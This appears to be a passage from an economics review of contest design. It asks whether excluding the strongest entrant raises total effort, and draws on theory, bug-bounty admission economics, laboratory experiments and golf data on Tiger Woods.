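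A race to discover something can be a lottery contest too. According to *Equivalent Contests*, Baye and Hoppe (2003) identified conditions under which Fullerton and McAfee's research contest and a standard model of patent races are both strategically equivalent to contests Tullock studied, meaning that entrants face the same payoffs and so make the same choices.

The research contest matches the lottery contest exactly only if tries are independent and equally promising whoever makes them, and each firm's cost per try is constant. In a race, if each entrant's chance per year of making the discovery is constant and proportional to its spending $x_i$, that entrant comes first with probability $x_i/X$, where $X$ is total effort. The payoffs match those of the lottery contest if entrants commit their spending at the start, only the first to succeed gains anything, and delay doesn't reduce the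 prize's value. If entrants instead pay as they go and stop when someone succeeds, a faster rival also reduces their costs by ending the race sooner, so the payoffs no longer match.

Where the match holds, the earlier result about bans also applies. In the running example, where A, B and C value the prize at 50, 20 and 19, banning A reduces the number of tries from 16.3 to 9.7. If one try in twenty meets some standard, the ban lowers the chance that the best idea meets it from 57% to 39%. In a race, the average wait for a discovery is 67% longer. So with a fixed prize, a sponsor who wants only the best result still has no reason to ban A.

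### Why a research sponsor might admit only two

Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, nevertheless concludes that a research contest should not be open to everyone, because each researcher makes less effort as the number of contestants grows. In Taylor's model, the sponsor can't observe how much research anyone does and a court can't verify the quality of the results, so an ordinary contract would be hard to enforce. A prize fixed in advance solves this problem.

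Total effort can rise while each entrant's effort falls, as it does when equal entrants join a lottery contest. Lower individual effort alone therefore doesn't justify a small field, and the case for one has to rest on costs.

Fullerton and McAfee work out these costs in a model where each firm pays a fixed cost to take part and the sponsor can charge an entry fee. They ask how many firms the sponsor should admit to get a given amount of research as cheaply as possible. For example, suppose the sponsor wants 100 tries, each try costs any firm $1,000, and the fixed cost is $5,000 per firm.

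| Firms | Prize needed | Tries per firm | Entry fee per firm | Sponsor's net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $200,000 | 50 | $45,000 | $110,000 |
| 3 | $150,000 | 33 | $11,667 | $115,000 |
| 5 | $125,000 | 20 | $0 | $125,000 |

A contest with two firms needs a larger prize than one with five, but the two firms also expect larger profits, which the sponsor recovers through the fees. The sponsor's net cost is then 100,000 dollars for the research plus 5,000 dollars for each firm. A single firm would win without doing any research, so the cheapest contest has two firms.

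Without entry fees the ranking reverses, because two firms would cost the sponsor 200,000 dollars and five would cost 125,000. If taking part had no fixed cost, the sponsor's cost after collecting fees would be the same for any number of firms. So the advice to admit two depends on both the fees and the fixed cost.

When firms differ in their cost per try, the sponsor adds them in order, starting with the cheapest. Fullerton and McAfee prove that admitting two firms is still best if the ratio of the last firm's cost to the average cost of all admitted firms never falls as more are added. The running example breaks this condition. With a prize of 1,000 dollars, a unit of work costs A 20 dollars, B 50 dollars and C a little under 53 dollars. The last firm's cost is 1.43 times the average when A and B compete, but only 1.29 times the average when C joins them.

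The next table applies their formulas to this example, leaving out fixed costs. Everyone pays the same fee, the most the weakest entrant would pay.

| Who is admitted | Prize needed per unit of work | Net cost per unit after fees |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $70.0 | $58.6 |
| All three | $61.3 | $57.6 |
| B and C | $102.6 | $53.9 |

Admitting C as well as A and B saves the sponsor about a dollar per unit, which even a small fixed cost would cancel. Banning A saves more, but Fullerton and McAfee don't consider this because they compare only fields that include the cheapest firms. When A and B compete, A still expects to gain 30 dollars per unit of work the sponsor gets, because the fee can't exceed what B would pay. B and C are so alike that a single fee takes nearly all of their expected gains.

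If the sponsor could charge A a separate, higher fee, keeping A would be much cheaper, at 28.6 dollars per unit for A and B compared with 51.3 for B and C. As in the all-pay auction, the ban helps only because the sponsor has no better way to make A give up some of the gain.

### Selling the places

A sponsor who doesn't know the firms' costs could auction the places. In a common kind of auction for two places, the two highest bidders get in and both pay the third-highest bid. Fullerton and McAfee show that the most efficient firms often don't bid the most.

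In such an auction, a firm should bid what a place would be worth if it only just got one. If more efficient firms bid more, a firm that only just gets in faces a rival more efficient than itself. So an efficient firm has low costs but must also expect a tougher rival. If costs are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some upper limit, the two effects cancel exactly. A firm with a cost of 10 and a rival whose cost is somewhere between 0 and 10 has the same prospects as a firm with a cost of 40 and a rival whose cost is somewhere between 0 and 40. Both would bid the same amount, so the sponsor can't use the bids to identify the more efficient firm.

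The problem is worse when firms already hold ideas of different quality. If the best existing idea is good enough, nobody does further research. When an attempt costs a tenth of the prize, this happens once that idea beats about 90% of what a new attempt might produce. In the auction, a firm with an idea that good would bid nothing, because if it barely won entry, its rival would hold an even better idea and win the prize.

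Fullerton and McAfee's solution is to choose who enters the research contest through an all-pay auction, in which every firm pays its bid whether or not it gets a place. Each admitted firm immediately receives an interim prize. A slightly higher bid then gives a firm a better chance of winning something valuable, so better-qualified firms always bid more. The interim prizes cost the sponsor nothing on average, because the firms' total bids rise by the same amount.

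This is elegant, but rejected applicants still have to pay. Large defence contractors might accept that, but independent researchers probably wouldn't, and some of the most able may not have the money.

### Two suppliers who name their own prizes

A field of two can be best even without entry fees. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, assume that the buyer can't collect money from suppliers in advance. As in Taylor's model, nobody can verify effort or quality in court, and the suppliers can't profit by selling the innovation themselves. Che and Gale find that, in a large class of contests, the buyer does best by inviting two suppliers to innovate and then having each bid the prize it wants.

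In *Innovation Contests*, each supplier first pays to produce an innovation of some quality and then offers it at a price. The supplier with the highest quality minus price wins. Research involves no luck, so a supplier gets the quality it pays for.

A small field helps because it gives each supplier more reason to improve the innovation. If a supplier made the innovation worth one more dollar to the buyer, it could ask for a dollar more without making its offer less attractive, but it would collect that dollar only if it won. With two equal suppliers, the improvement is worth 50 cents on average to the supplier who makes it. With ten, it is worth 10 cents, so each supplier stops improving its work much sooner. A single supplier would have every reason to do good work but could charge the buyer the innovation's full value.

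If the suppliers are unequal, Che and Gale find that the buyer should keep the most efficient one but handicap it, much like the advice for an all-pay auction. Without the handicap, that supplier can beat the rival's best offer and still charge a high price. Fu and Wu also keep the two strongest entrants when the organiser wants the winner's effort to be high, even though luck affects who wins in their model.

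### When nobody knows which approach will work

Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, defend large fields on the grounds that two strong entrants may both miss an idea that someone else would have had. They had in mind companies such as InnoCentive, which then put its clients' scientific problems to 95,000 registered solvers, typically for prizes of $10,000 to $50,000.

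They distinguish three types of problem. In an expertise-based project, such as adapting a known chemical process to a new factory, the result depends only on knowledge and effort. In an ideation project, such as designing a new kind of binder, entrants are equally able but can't predict the sponsor's taste, so each submits one idea. In a trial-and-error project, such as finding a pill that reduces grey hair, each entrant runs experiments and submits the best result.

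For ideation projects, let $\theta$ measure how much effort improves an idea and $\mu$ how widely the sponsor's reactions vary. With $n$ entrants, the part of the expected best result that depends on $n$ is

$$\theta \ln\frac{n-1}{n^2} + \mu \ln n.$$

As the number of entrants grows, the left-hand term falls because each entrant makes less effort, and the right-hand term rises because the sponsor sees more ideas. If $\mu$ is twice $\theta$, the sum is $\theta\ln(n-1)$. Going from two entrants to ten then cuts each entrant's effort by 64%, but improves the expected best result by as much as multiplying everyone's effort by nine would.

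If $\mu$ is small, the formula's value can fall as $n$ rises. But entrants then compete so hard on effort that they would lose money in a large field, so some would stay out. Whenever all $n$ are willing to take part, the formula implies that adding the $n$th entrant raises the expected best result.

Terwiesch and Xu conclude that, for a sponsor who cares only about the best result, open entry is always best in ideation and trial-and-error projects, and is best in expertise-based projects if expertise varies enough relative to the return on effort. They also find that in the first two types of project the sponsor should charge no entry fee and might gain by paying some of the entrants' fixed costs. If the sponsor cares about the average result, as with a television talent show that has to broadcast the weak performances, open entry is not best for any of the three types.

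The contrast with Fullerton and McAfee depends on whether existing entrants could make the extra tries themselves. In a trial-and-error project they could, since two firms with 50 tries each are as good as 100 firms with one try each. The benefit of a larger field is limited in such a project. Going from two entrants to ten raises the number of tries by 80%, and adding any number of further entrants would raise it by at most another 11%. In an ideation project, existing entrants couldn't replace new ones in this way, because another hour's work by the same designer doesn't produce a different designer's idea.

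*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects a mistake in Terwiesch and Xu's analysis of expertise-based projects. In their formula, every entrant spends exactly what they expect to win. This can't be right for the most able entrants, who could match a weaker rival's result while spending less. The correction shows that some highly expert entrants may work harder as the field grows, because their best rival is likely to be better. The most able entrants in the model with private abilities responded the same way. Open entry is therefore best more often than Terwiesch and Xu thought.

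Adding entrants doesn't always add variety. Suppose exactly one of two approaches will work, everyone thinks the first has a 70% chance, and entrants who succeed together share the prize equally. If two entrants both choose the first approach, each expects 35% of the prize. Switching would give only 30%, so both stay, and the sponsor has a 30% chance of getting nothing. A third entrant would expect only 23% from joining them, so it would choose the second approach, and the sponsor would be sure to get a solution.

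The sponsor could also encourage variety by changing how suppliers get paid. Letina and Schmutzler's *Inducing Variety* finds that the best contest for the sponsor lets suppliers ask for only a low price or a high one. A supplier can win at the high price only by offering something much better than its rival, which gives both a reason to take different approaches.

### Paying for each new flaw

A bounty is a payment for each valid flaw someone reports, or for the first report of a particular flaw. A programme that pays for every new flaw has no single winner, so a strong entrant lowers the others' expected earnings much less than in the contests above. The sponsor cares about how many different flaws the entrants find in total.

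Suppose a piece of software has 100 equally hard flaws. A finds each with a probability of 50%, B with 20% and C with 19%, independently of one another. On average the three find

$$100\,\bigl(1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.81\bigr) = 67.6$$

different flaws. B and C alone would find 35.2. A therefore adds 32.4 flaws, not 50, because B or C would have found the rest anyway.

A discourages the others here, because some of their finds become duplicates. Suppose only the first report of a flaw earns a bounty, and A and B are equally likely to be first when both find it. Leaving C aside, B is then paid for 15 flaws instead of 20. Losing a quarter of the income might make B search less. But if A were excluded, B and C would each have to find about 43 flaws instead of about 20 to replace A's finds, and the resulting one-third increase in B's pay seems unlikely to achieve that.

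An entrant's strength is also a poor guide to how much it adds. If A would have found every flaw that B finds, B adds nothing. If C knows an obscure part of the software that nobody else examines, all 19 flaws that C finds are new, even though C is the weakest of the three.

But it takes the sponsor time to triage each report, which means checking whether it is valid, new and important. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at Google triage every report that outsiders submit, although most don't lead to any bug in a product. Several reports can also concern the same underlying problem.

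These costs lead to a simple test for admitting an entrant. Let $q$ be the share of the entrant's reports that are valid, and $d$ the chance that a valid report duplicates something others have found or would find. Let $V$ be what a new flaw is worth to the sponsor after paying the bounty, and $t$ the cost of checking a report. A report brings in $V$ with probability $q(1-d)$ and always costs $t$, so the entrant is worth admitting if

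$$q(1-d)V > t, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{t}{(1-d)V}.$$

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates from a real programme.

| Value of a new flaw, $V$ | Chance of duplication, $d$ | Cost of checking, $t$ | Break-even valid share, $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20% | $200 | 5% |
| $5,000 | 80% | $200 | 20% |
| $5,000 | 20% | $1,000 | 25% |
| $500 | 20% | $200 | 50% |

In the first row, the sponsor breaks even with 19 invalid reports for every valid one. A programme should therefore tolerate many invalid reports if the flaws it finds are valuable and reports are cheap to check. It should be much more selective if the flaws are minor or if an expert has to spend a day on each report.

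The sponsor should apply the test to the next entrant rather than the average one. A programme may lose money on newcomers if only 3% of their reports are valid, even when 30% of all its reports are. Duplicate reports also tend to become more likely as a programme grows, because earlier entrants have found the easy flaws.

The test is too lenient when the triage team is at full capacity. Suppose 6% of a newcomer's reports are valid. With the figures in the first row, each report is worth 240 dollars before the cost of checking, so it passes. But if checking it keeps the team from reaching a report by someone whose reports are 30% valid, the sponsor loses 1,200 dollars to gain 240. Such a sponsor should either hire more people to check reports or admit only entrants whose reports are worth more than the ones they would displace.

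### Penalties and malicious hackers

Instead of excluding people, the sponsor can charge a penalty for each invalid report. Without one, anybody who has already written a report might as well send it, however doubtful it is. With a bounty of $R$ and a penalty of $f$, an entrant gains by sending a report only if

$$q(1-d)R > (1-q)f,$$

where $q$ is now the chance that this particular report is valid. If the bounty is 1,000 dollars and $d$ is 20%, a penalty of about 42 dollars deters reports with less than a 5% chance of being valid, which are the ones the sponsor doesn't want in the first row of the table.

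A larger penalty also encourages entrants to check their own work. Suppose an entrant has a finding with a 30% chance of being valid and can test it for 50 dollars. If the penalty is 42 dollars, testing saves the entrant only about 29 dollars on average, so the entrant sends the report untested. If the penalty is 100 dollars, testing saves 70 dollars on average, so the entrant tests the finding and discards it if it fails. This spares the sponsor a 200-dollar check.

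Penalties work only if entrants can estimate their own chances and trust the sponsor to judge fairly. A sponsor who collects the penalties and decides which reports are valid has a conflict of interest. Beginners may also stay away because they can't yet tell a good report from a bad one, even if some of them would have found something new.

Entrants can differ in honesty as well as skill. According to Wang and colleagues, Gal-Or and colleagues (2024) use a model to compare the incentives and effort of expert and non-expert "white hat" hackers, who report the flaws they find, and "black hats", who exploit them. In the admission test, experts and non-experts differ mainly in $q$. Black hats affect $V$, because a flaw they are likely to find soon is more urgent to fix.

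If anyone can already use the software, a closed bounty programme leaves black hats free to look for flaws and reduces the number of people looking for the same flaws on the sponsor's behalf. The sponsor has more reason to be selective if taking part gives people access they wouldn't otherwise have, such as to source code or an unreleased product. Suppose an entrant would send 20 reports, 10% of them valid, with the other figures as in the first row. Those reports are worth 4,000 dollars to the sponsor after the cost of checking. If misuse of the access would cost a million dollars, a 0.4% chance of it would cancel that benefit.

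## Laboratory tests of excluding the strongest entrant

In a laboratory experiment in Berlin, mentioned earlier, Fehr and Schmid found that bans did not raise total effort. They chose conditions that favour a ban: an all-pay auction with known valuations and two nearly equal weaker entrants. They barred the strongest entrant about half the time.

### The Berlin experiment

The experiment had 144 students in 24 groups of six. In each of 50 rounds, a computer split every group at random into two contests of three and assigned the valuations, so each student was sometimes the strongest entrant and sometimes one of the weaker two. The valuations were 30, 16 and 15 points in 14 of the groups, and 51, 16 and 15 in the other ten. The computer decided at random whether to exclude the strongest entrant and told the students its decision before they bid. After each round, the students saw the winning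 bid and their own earnings.

According to the exclusion formula, banning the strongest entrant should raise total effort by 18% when that entrant's valuation is 30 and by 38% when it is 51.

| Average bids | Theory, strongest at 30 | Observed | Theory, strongest at 51 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest entrant | 8.0 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 15.1 |
| Other two, strongest present | 4.3 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
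| Total with all three | 12.3 | 17.8 | 10.5 | 18.3 |
| Total with the strongest barred | 14.5 | 16.9 | 14.5 | 14.5 |

In the first treatment, total effort was 0.9 points lower with the ban, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second, it was 3.8 points lower, which was statistically significant.

The two weaker entrants responded to the ban about as strongly as the theory predicts. Together they bid 12.8 points more in the first treatment and 11.3 more in the second, compared with predicted increases of 10.3 and 12.0. So the strongest entrant's presence had discouraged them from bidding. But the ban also removed the strongest entrant's own bid, which was 72% higher than predicted in the first treatment and 88% higher in the second.

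This experiment is only weak evidence that a ban does more harm when the strongest entrant is more dominant. Total effort with all three entrants present was almost the same in both treatments. Most of the difference in the ban's effect comes from the contests without the strongest entrant, where total effort was 16.9 in one treatment and 14.5 in the other, even though the two remaining entrants had valuations of 16 and 15 in both. Different students took part in the two treatments, so some of that difference may come from differences between the groups.

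### Paying to be sure of winning

The strongest entrant could expect to win for certain by bidding slightly more than 16, the second-highest valuation. Fehr and Schmid call a bid of 16 or more "safe". The strongest entrants made safe bids 63% of the time when their valuation was 30 and 74% of the time when it was 51. About three-quarters of the bids above 16 were no higher than 17. The strongest entrants spread their lower bids fairly evenly between 0 and 16, as the theory predicts.

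Safe bids were less profitable than lower ones. With a valuation of 30, the strongest entrants earned 11.0 points on average from a safe bid and 14.9 from a lower one. With a valuation of 51, the averages were 30.4 and 35.9. Safe bids still lost about 6% of the time, because weaker entrants sometimes bid more than the prize was worth to them.

In equilibrium, the strongest entrant earns as much on average from a safe bid as from a lower one. If the strongest always made a safe bid, the others would do best to bid nothing, so total effort would equal the second-highest valuation. After a ban, the theory predicts a total no higher than the third-highest valuation. A ban therefore can't raise total effort if the strongest always makes a safe bid and the others behave as the theory predicts. In the running example, A would bid 20, which is more than the 18.5 that B and C would together bid without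 A.

This isn't an equilibrium, because if the others never bid, the strongest could win by bidding almost nothing. But in Berlin, at least one of the two weaker entrants bid in about 45% of rounds, which gave the strongest some reason to keep bidding high.

Fehr and Schmid also recalculated total effort using the weaker entrants' actual bids and the 8 points the theory predicts for the strongest. The total with all three present would have been 12.1 in the first treatment and 11.3 in the second, significantly less than the 16.9 and 14.5 after a ban. This assumes that the weaker two wouldn't have responded to lower bids from the strongest. They might well have bid more, but they would have had to roughly double their bids to cancel the benefit of the ban.

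The two treatments also differ in how much the strongest entrants had to overbid for the ban to fail. With a valuation of 30, they bid 13.7 on average, and the ban would have raised total effort if that average had been below 12.8. With a valuation of 51, they bid 15.1 on average, and the break-even point was 11.3. In the first treatment, the result would therefore have reversed if the strongest entrants had bid 7% less and the others hadn't reacted.

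### Varying the valuations

Before these sessions, Fehr and Schmid ran two other treatments with 72 students, in which the valuations changed every round. In theory, the ban should always have raised total effort in one treatment and lowered it in the other.

| Treatment | Theory, all three | Theory, after ban | Observed, all three | Observed, after ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban should raise total effort | 11.7 | 14.3 | 18.5 | 14.0 |
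| Ban should lower total effort | 14.6 | 11.4 | 21.6 | 13.6 |

Banning the strongest entrant significantly lowered total effort in both treatments. Because of a programming error, the two weaker entrants had equal valuations in about a fifth of the cases in the first treatment. In theory, a ban always raises total effort when those valuations are equal, so the error can't explain why the ban failed to do so. Leaving those cases out gives much the same results.

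The strongest entrants again made safe bids almost two-thirds of the time. But when Fehr and Schmid replaced those entrants' bids with the bids theory predicts, the ban's advantage was only 1.2 points and not statistically significant. With just six groups in each treatment, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Still, the evidence that a ban would have worked if the strongest entrants had bid as predicted comes mainly from the later sessions.

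### Why strong entrants bid so much

Fehr and Schmid suggest in an earlier version of the paper that strong entrants fear regret. Someone with a valuation of 51 who bids 10 and loses knows that a bid of 17 would almost certainly have earned them 34 points. With a valuation of 30, they would have missed out on only 13 points. Fear of regret would therefore explain why safe bids were more common when the strongest entrant was further ahead.

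Limited reasoning could also produce safe bids. If the strongest entrant assumes that the others bid at random between zero and their own valuations, the best response is a bid of about 16. But this is true whether the strongest entrant's valuation is 30 or 51, so it doesn't explain why safe bids were more common at 51. Fehr and Schmid argue that loss aversion doesn't explain the difference either, because the amount an entrant loses depends on their bid and not on their valuation.

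The difference between 63% and 74% is only marginally significant in the simplest test, so it isn't conclusive on its own. The earlier treatments provide stronger evidence. In them, each extra point of difference between the top two valuations made a safe bid about three percentage points more likely, although the effect weakened when the gap was large.

Risk aversion could explain this pattern too, since a stronger entrant has more to lose by not winning. Students who avoided risk in a separate lottery task were about five percentage points more likely to make safe bids, but this difference wasn't significant, and a single lottery task measures risk aversion poorly. Regret is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't measure it directly.

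Students were also more likely to make a safe bid after seeing a high winning bid in the previous round. Those who had bid high as weaker entrants in the first 20 rounds made more safe bids when they later became the strongest entrant, perhaps because they expected others to bid as they had.

### Stakes, practice and changing roles

The stakes were small. Ten points were worth one euro, and only ten of the 50 rounds counted towards a student's pay. In a round that counted, a safe bid therefore cost the strongest entrant about 40 to 55 cents in expected profit. People might pay that much to avoid losing but be unwilling to do weeks of unnecessary work for the same reason.

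Changing roles every round may also have encouraged high bids, because participants had little time to get used to being the favourite. Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech (2022), in *Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants*, kept 240 participants in Bonn in the same role for 20 rounds at a time. Each contest had two entrants, who valued the prize at 180 and 60. Without an effective cap on bids, the stronger entrants often bid about 60, the safe bid here, but their average bid was 33.3, only 11% above the predicted 30.

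If the strongest entrants in Berlin had overbid by only 11%, and the others had bid as they did, the ban would have raised total effort in both main treatments. Students in the Bonn contests also faced only one rival and saw both bids after each round, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of stable roles. It does suggest that whether the ban fails depends on how much strong entrants overbid, which varies between experiments.

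### Caps and tie-breaking rules

The Bonn experiment tested ways to help the weaker entrant without excluding anyone. Some treatments capped bids, and some also favoured the weaker entrant in a tie, which matters because many people bid exactly at the cap. The observed totals below come from the second half of each 20-round block, after students had had time to learn.

| Rule | Predicted total | Observed total |
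|---|---|---|
| No effective cap | 40.0 | 45.7 |
| Cap of 29, ties split evenly | 58.0 | 45.4 |
| Cap of 53, ties split evenly | 40.0 | 52.8 |
| Cap of 53, weaker entrant wins five ties in six | 80.3 | 51.9 |
| Cap of 53, weaker entrant wins every tie | 68.6 | 58.2 |

The cap of 29 follows Che and Gale's proposal. It raised the weaker entrant's average bid from 12.4 to 20.2 but lowered the stronger entrant's from 33.3 to 25.2, so total effort hardly changed. Like the ban in Berlin, it encouraged the weaker entrant but prevented high bids from the stronger one.

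Llorente-Saguer and colleagues conclude that no increase in total effort under the milder cap was statistically significant. But in their pairwise tests, total effort was significantly higher when the weaker entrant won every tie than when there was no effective cap (p = 0.006). This result needs replication because it was one of ten comparisons, but it is more promising than any result from the bans in Berlin.

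They argue that limited reasoning best explains their data, including why even the stronger entrants sometimes bid zero. But their model allows several starting assumptions and several levels of reasoning, and under each assumption at least one level predicts a bid at or near zero. This flexibility makes the model easy to fit to the data afterwards, which weakens the support for their explanation.

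### Unequal lottery contests

Overspending is also common in lottery contests. *Over-dissipation and convergence in rent-seeking experiments* (2012) traces the finding to Millner and Pratt (1989) and lists many replications. In *Do too many cooks always spoil the stew?*, Davis and Reilly (1998) found that participants spent more in all-pay auctions than in lotteries, as the theory predicts, but that overall spending was higher than predicted.

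In *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm tested whether strong entrants reduce their effort in two-person lottery contests, using 192 students recruited in Munich. Each point bought one lottery ticket, except in the unequal contests, where it bought the stronger entrant two. Theory predicts that both entrants will spend 11% less in the unequal contest than in the equal one.

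| Average spending in later rounds | Prize of 200 points | Prize of 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Each entrant, equal contest | 60.3 | 260.3 |
| Weaker entrant, unequal contest | 54.0 | 191.2 |
| Stronger entrant, unequal contest | 58.7 | 259.0 |

With the larger prize, total spending fell by about 14%, close to the prediction, but almost all of the fall came from the weaker entrant. March and Sahm explain this by disappointment aversion, with favourites continuing to spend because they expect to win and so would feel worse about losing. If strong entrants in lottery contests don't ease off, banning them would reduce total effort by even more than the theory implies.

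Other experiments that March and Sahm review give mixed results. In one, both entrants spent less when one had a cost advantage of four to one. In another, both spent less at a ratio of about 2.3 to one, although the prize was worth only 20 pence. So strong entrants may spend less when the gap is large or the prize is small.

The Munich results also suggest that overspending may shrink as stakes rise. Stronger entrants spent 32% more than predicted when the prize was worth two euros, but 17% more when it was worth ten. But the larger prize always came after 20 rounds with the smaller one, so practice could explain the difference instead.

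### Choosing whether to compete

A strong entrant can also keep people from entering. To study this, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, had students at Purdue University add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could in five minutes. The students could take 40 cents for each correct answer or compete for 20 dollars against three people whose scores came from earlier sessions. Before choosing, they saw how many problems each rival had solved when paid per answer.

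In one version, the best score won the whole prize. In the other, the four competitors shared the prize in proportion to their scores.

| Rivals | Entered when the best score won everything | Entered when scores shared the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Group with a superstar | 7% | 51% |
| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| Stronger group without a superstar | 25% | 43% |

Staying out was often sensible. Someone who expected to solve 12 problems could earn $4.80 for certain by staying out, so competing for the whole prize was worthwhile only if their chance of winning was at least 24%. The superstars had solved 22 problems on average.

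Those who entered solved about as many problems under either prize rule, and their scores didn't depend on their rivals' ability. In a short task like this, people may work as fast as they can once they have decided to compete. If so, excluding the strongest entrant would help mainly by attracting more entrants, not by making existing ones work harder.

Cason and colleagues didn't test a ban, but its effect can be roughly calculated from their figures. Suppose one superstar solves 22 problems and three ordinary people would each solve 12 if they entered. If the best score wins the whole prize and 7% of the ordinary people enter, the contest produces about 24.5 correct answers on average. Banning the superstar would raise that number only if more than 68% of the ordinary people then entered, and to at most 36. Keeping the superstar but sharing the prize would produce about 40, because half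 of the ordinary people would enter. But sharing the prize, like a handicap, requires a numerical measure of each person's work.

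## Field data from sport and online contests

Researchers can bar the strongest entrant from a laboratory contest, but in the field they usually have to wait for that entrant to stay away. Records from sport and online contests therefore show how the other entrants perform when a dominant rival is present or absent. An organiser considering a ban also needs to know how much effort the rival would have contributed.

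A star's decision to stay away also differs from exclusion by the organiser, because stars choose their events and tend to pick harder ones with larger prizes. The records also mostly measure performance, which can fall because of nerves even when someone tries as hard as ever. Boudreau, Lakhani and colleagues, in *Field evidence on individual behavior & performance in rank-order tournaments*, note that field studies often lack direct evidence on effort.

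### Golf with and without Tiger Woods

Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, used data from 1999 to 2010 on men's professional golf in the United States, which Tiger Woods dominated for several years. Woods skipped many tournaments, so Brown could compare the same golfer's scores on the same course with and without Woods in the field, controlling for weather, prize money and the quality of the other players.

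Brown found that other golfers scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round when Woods played, and 0.8 strokes worse over a whole tournament, normally four rounds. The effect was larger for the world's top 20, at 0.6 strokes in the first round and 1.4 over the tournament. These differences matter because fewer than two strokes separate first and second place on average, according to extracts from Brown's paper in Least Thing's *The Superstar Effect* (2012).

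Several details are consistent with Woods discouraging his rivals. The effect disappeared when he was playing badly. *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011) reports that rivals had fewer very good and very bad holes when Woods played, so they didn't seem to be taking more risks to catch up. If organisers had made courses harder because Woods was playing, weaker players should have been hurt at least as much as stronger ones. But Kellogg Insight's *Golf Lessons* (2009), which describes an earlier version of the study, reports no significant change among players with little chance of winning.

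It is less clear that golfers reduced their effort. Brown calculates that playing one stroke better in every event with Woods would have earned an average ranked golfer only about $28,000 more over eight years, on total winnings of $3.4 million. But golfers would be discouraged only if a stroke were worth less with Woods in the field than without him, and this figure covers only events with Woods. Some professionals who heard about the results thought the problem was that golfers tried too hard.

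The prizes also differ from those in most of the models above. The winner takes 18% of the prize money, the runner-up takes 10.8%, and about half the field wins something, according to *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?* (Babington, Goerg and Kitchens, 2017). A golfer who is sure to finish behind Woods therefore still has a strong incentive to finish high. Most of a top golfer's income comes from advertising and endorsements, so the prize money doesn't measure what winning is worth.

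If Brown's averages are taken at face value, a ban would help an organiser who wants good scores from the whole field. A typical tournament has 144 entrants, so an improvement of 0.2 strokes each adds up to about 29 strokes in the first round, and no golfer is that much better than the person who would take the vacant place. A ban works in the three-entrant examples only if the two remaining entrants each do much more, but in a large field a tiny improvement by everyone is enough. It is therefore important to know whether the average effect is real.

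### Counting tournaments instead of scores

Connolly and Rendleman argued in a 2014 comment that Brown's finding may not be reliable. According to Babington and colleagues, they objected that Brown's sample left out some tournaments and that the margins of error didn't allow for conditions that everyone in a tournament shares.

All the golfers in a tournament play the same course with the same hole positions, so if the course happens to be difficult in a year when Woods plays, more than a hundred of them score worse for a reason unrelated to him. Brown's 35,000 first-round scores come from only 269 tournaments, and for this question the number of tournaments matters more than the number of scores.

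Babington and colleagues repeated the analysis, then added the missing tournaments. The table gives the estimated number of strokes that Woods's presence added to other players' scores. The 95% ranges are based on the standard errors that allow for shared conditions and for each player's good and bad seasons.

| Players and period | Brown's estimate | Replication | With added tournaments | 95% range, with added tournaments |
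|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20, first round | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.68 | −0.01 to 1.37 |
| Ranked 21 to 200, first round | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.25 to 0.60 |
| Unranked, first round | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.22 | −0.20 to 0.64 |
| Top 20, whole tournament | 1.36 | 1.17 | 1.09 | −0.9 to 3.1 |
| Ranked 21 to 200, whole tournament | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.06 | −1.3 to 1.4 |
| Unranked, whole tournament | 0.60 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −1.5 to 1.4 |

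Babington and colleagues find only a first-round effect of about two-thirds of a stroke on the top 20, and it is borderline. The whole-tournament effect on players ranked 21 to 200, the firmest of Brown's six estimates, almost disappears in their analysis, perhaps partly because they had no television ratings to include. Connolly and Rendleman included ratings and reproduced Brown's tournament results, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they added more tournaments and allowed for shared conditions.

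The re-examination removes the basis for the 29-stroke calculation, which relied on small changes among ordinary players that the data can't distinguish from zero. It doesn't show that Woods had no effect, because its ranges are wide enough to include most of Brown's original estimates.

In the same data, top-20 players scored 6.0 strokes worse in tournaments with Woods than in those without, but the difference shrinks to 1.1 strokes after adjustment for the course, the weather and the field. Most of the raw gap therefore seems to reflect which events Woods entered. The adjusted estimates rely on tournaments that Woods entered in some years and skipped in others, and they would be wrong if his reasons for skipping were related to how difficult the course would be that year.

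Connolly and Rendleman had earlier found a different effect in *How Dominant and Intimidating is Tiger Woods* (2008). They estimated that golfers who played alongside Woods between 1998 and 2001 scored 0.46 strokes per round worse than normal, a much larger effect than on the rest of the field. This looks more like intimidation or distraction than discouragement, because discouragement should affect everyone competing with Woods for the same prizes, not mainly his playing partners. However, Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) used the tour's nearly random groupings and found no such effect.

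### Other dominant athletes

Babington and colleagues also looked for the effect in women's golf and alpine skiing. When Annika Sörenstam, the dominant female golfer of the early 2000s, took part, highly ranked rivals scored about 0.6 strokes better over the tournament, but the margin of error was nearly two strokes either way. In skiing, highly ranked rivals' times showed no clear change when Hermann Maier or Lindsey Vonn raced. In the men's downhill, these rivals were an estimated 1.3 seconds slower when Maier raced, with a range from about 3 seconds faster to 5.5 seconds slower. Babington and colleagues conclude that superior talent doesn't discourage professional athletes, but these estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion.

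Results from other sports are mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin list one study in which a superstar's presence made rivals perform worse at chess, and others in which it made them perform better in sprinting, track and field, and swimming. Babington and colleagues left out running and swimming because people who compete side by side can affect one another directly, for example when a fast rival sets the pace.

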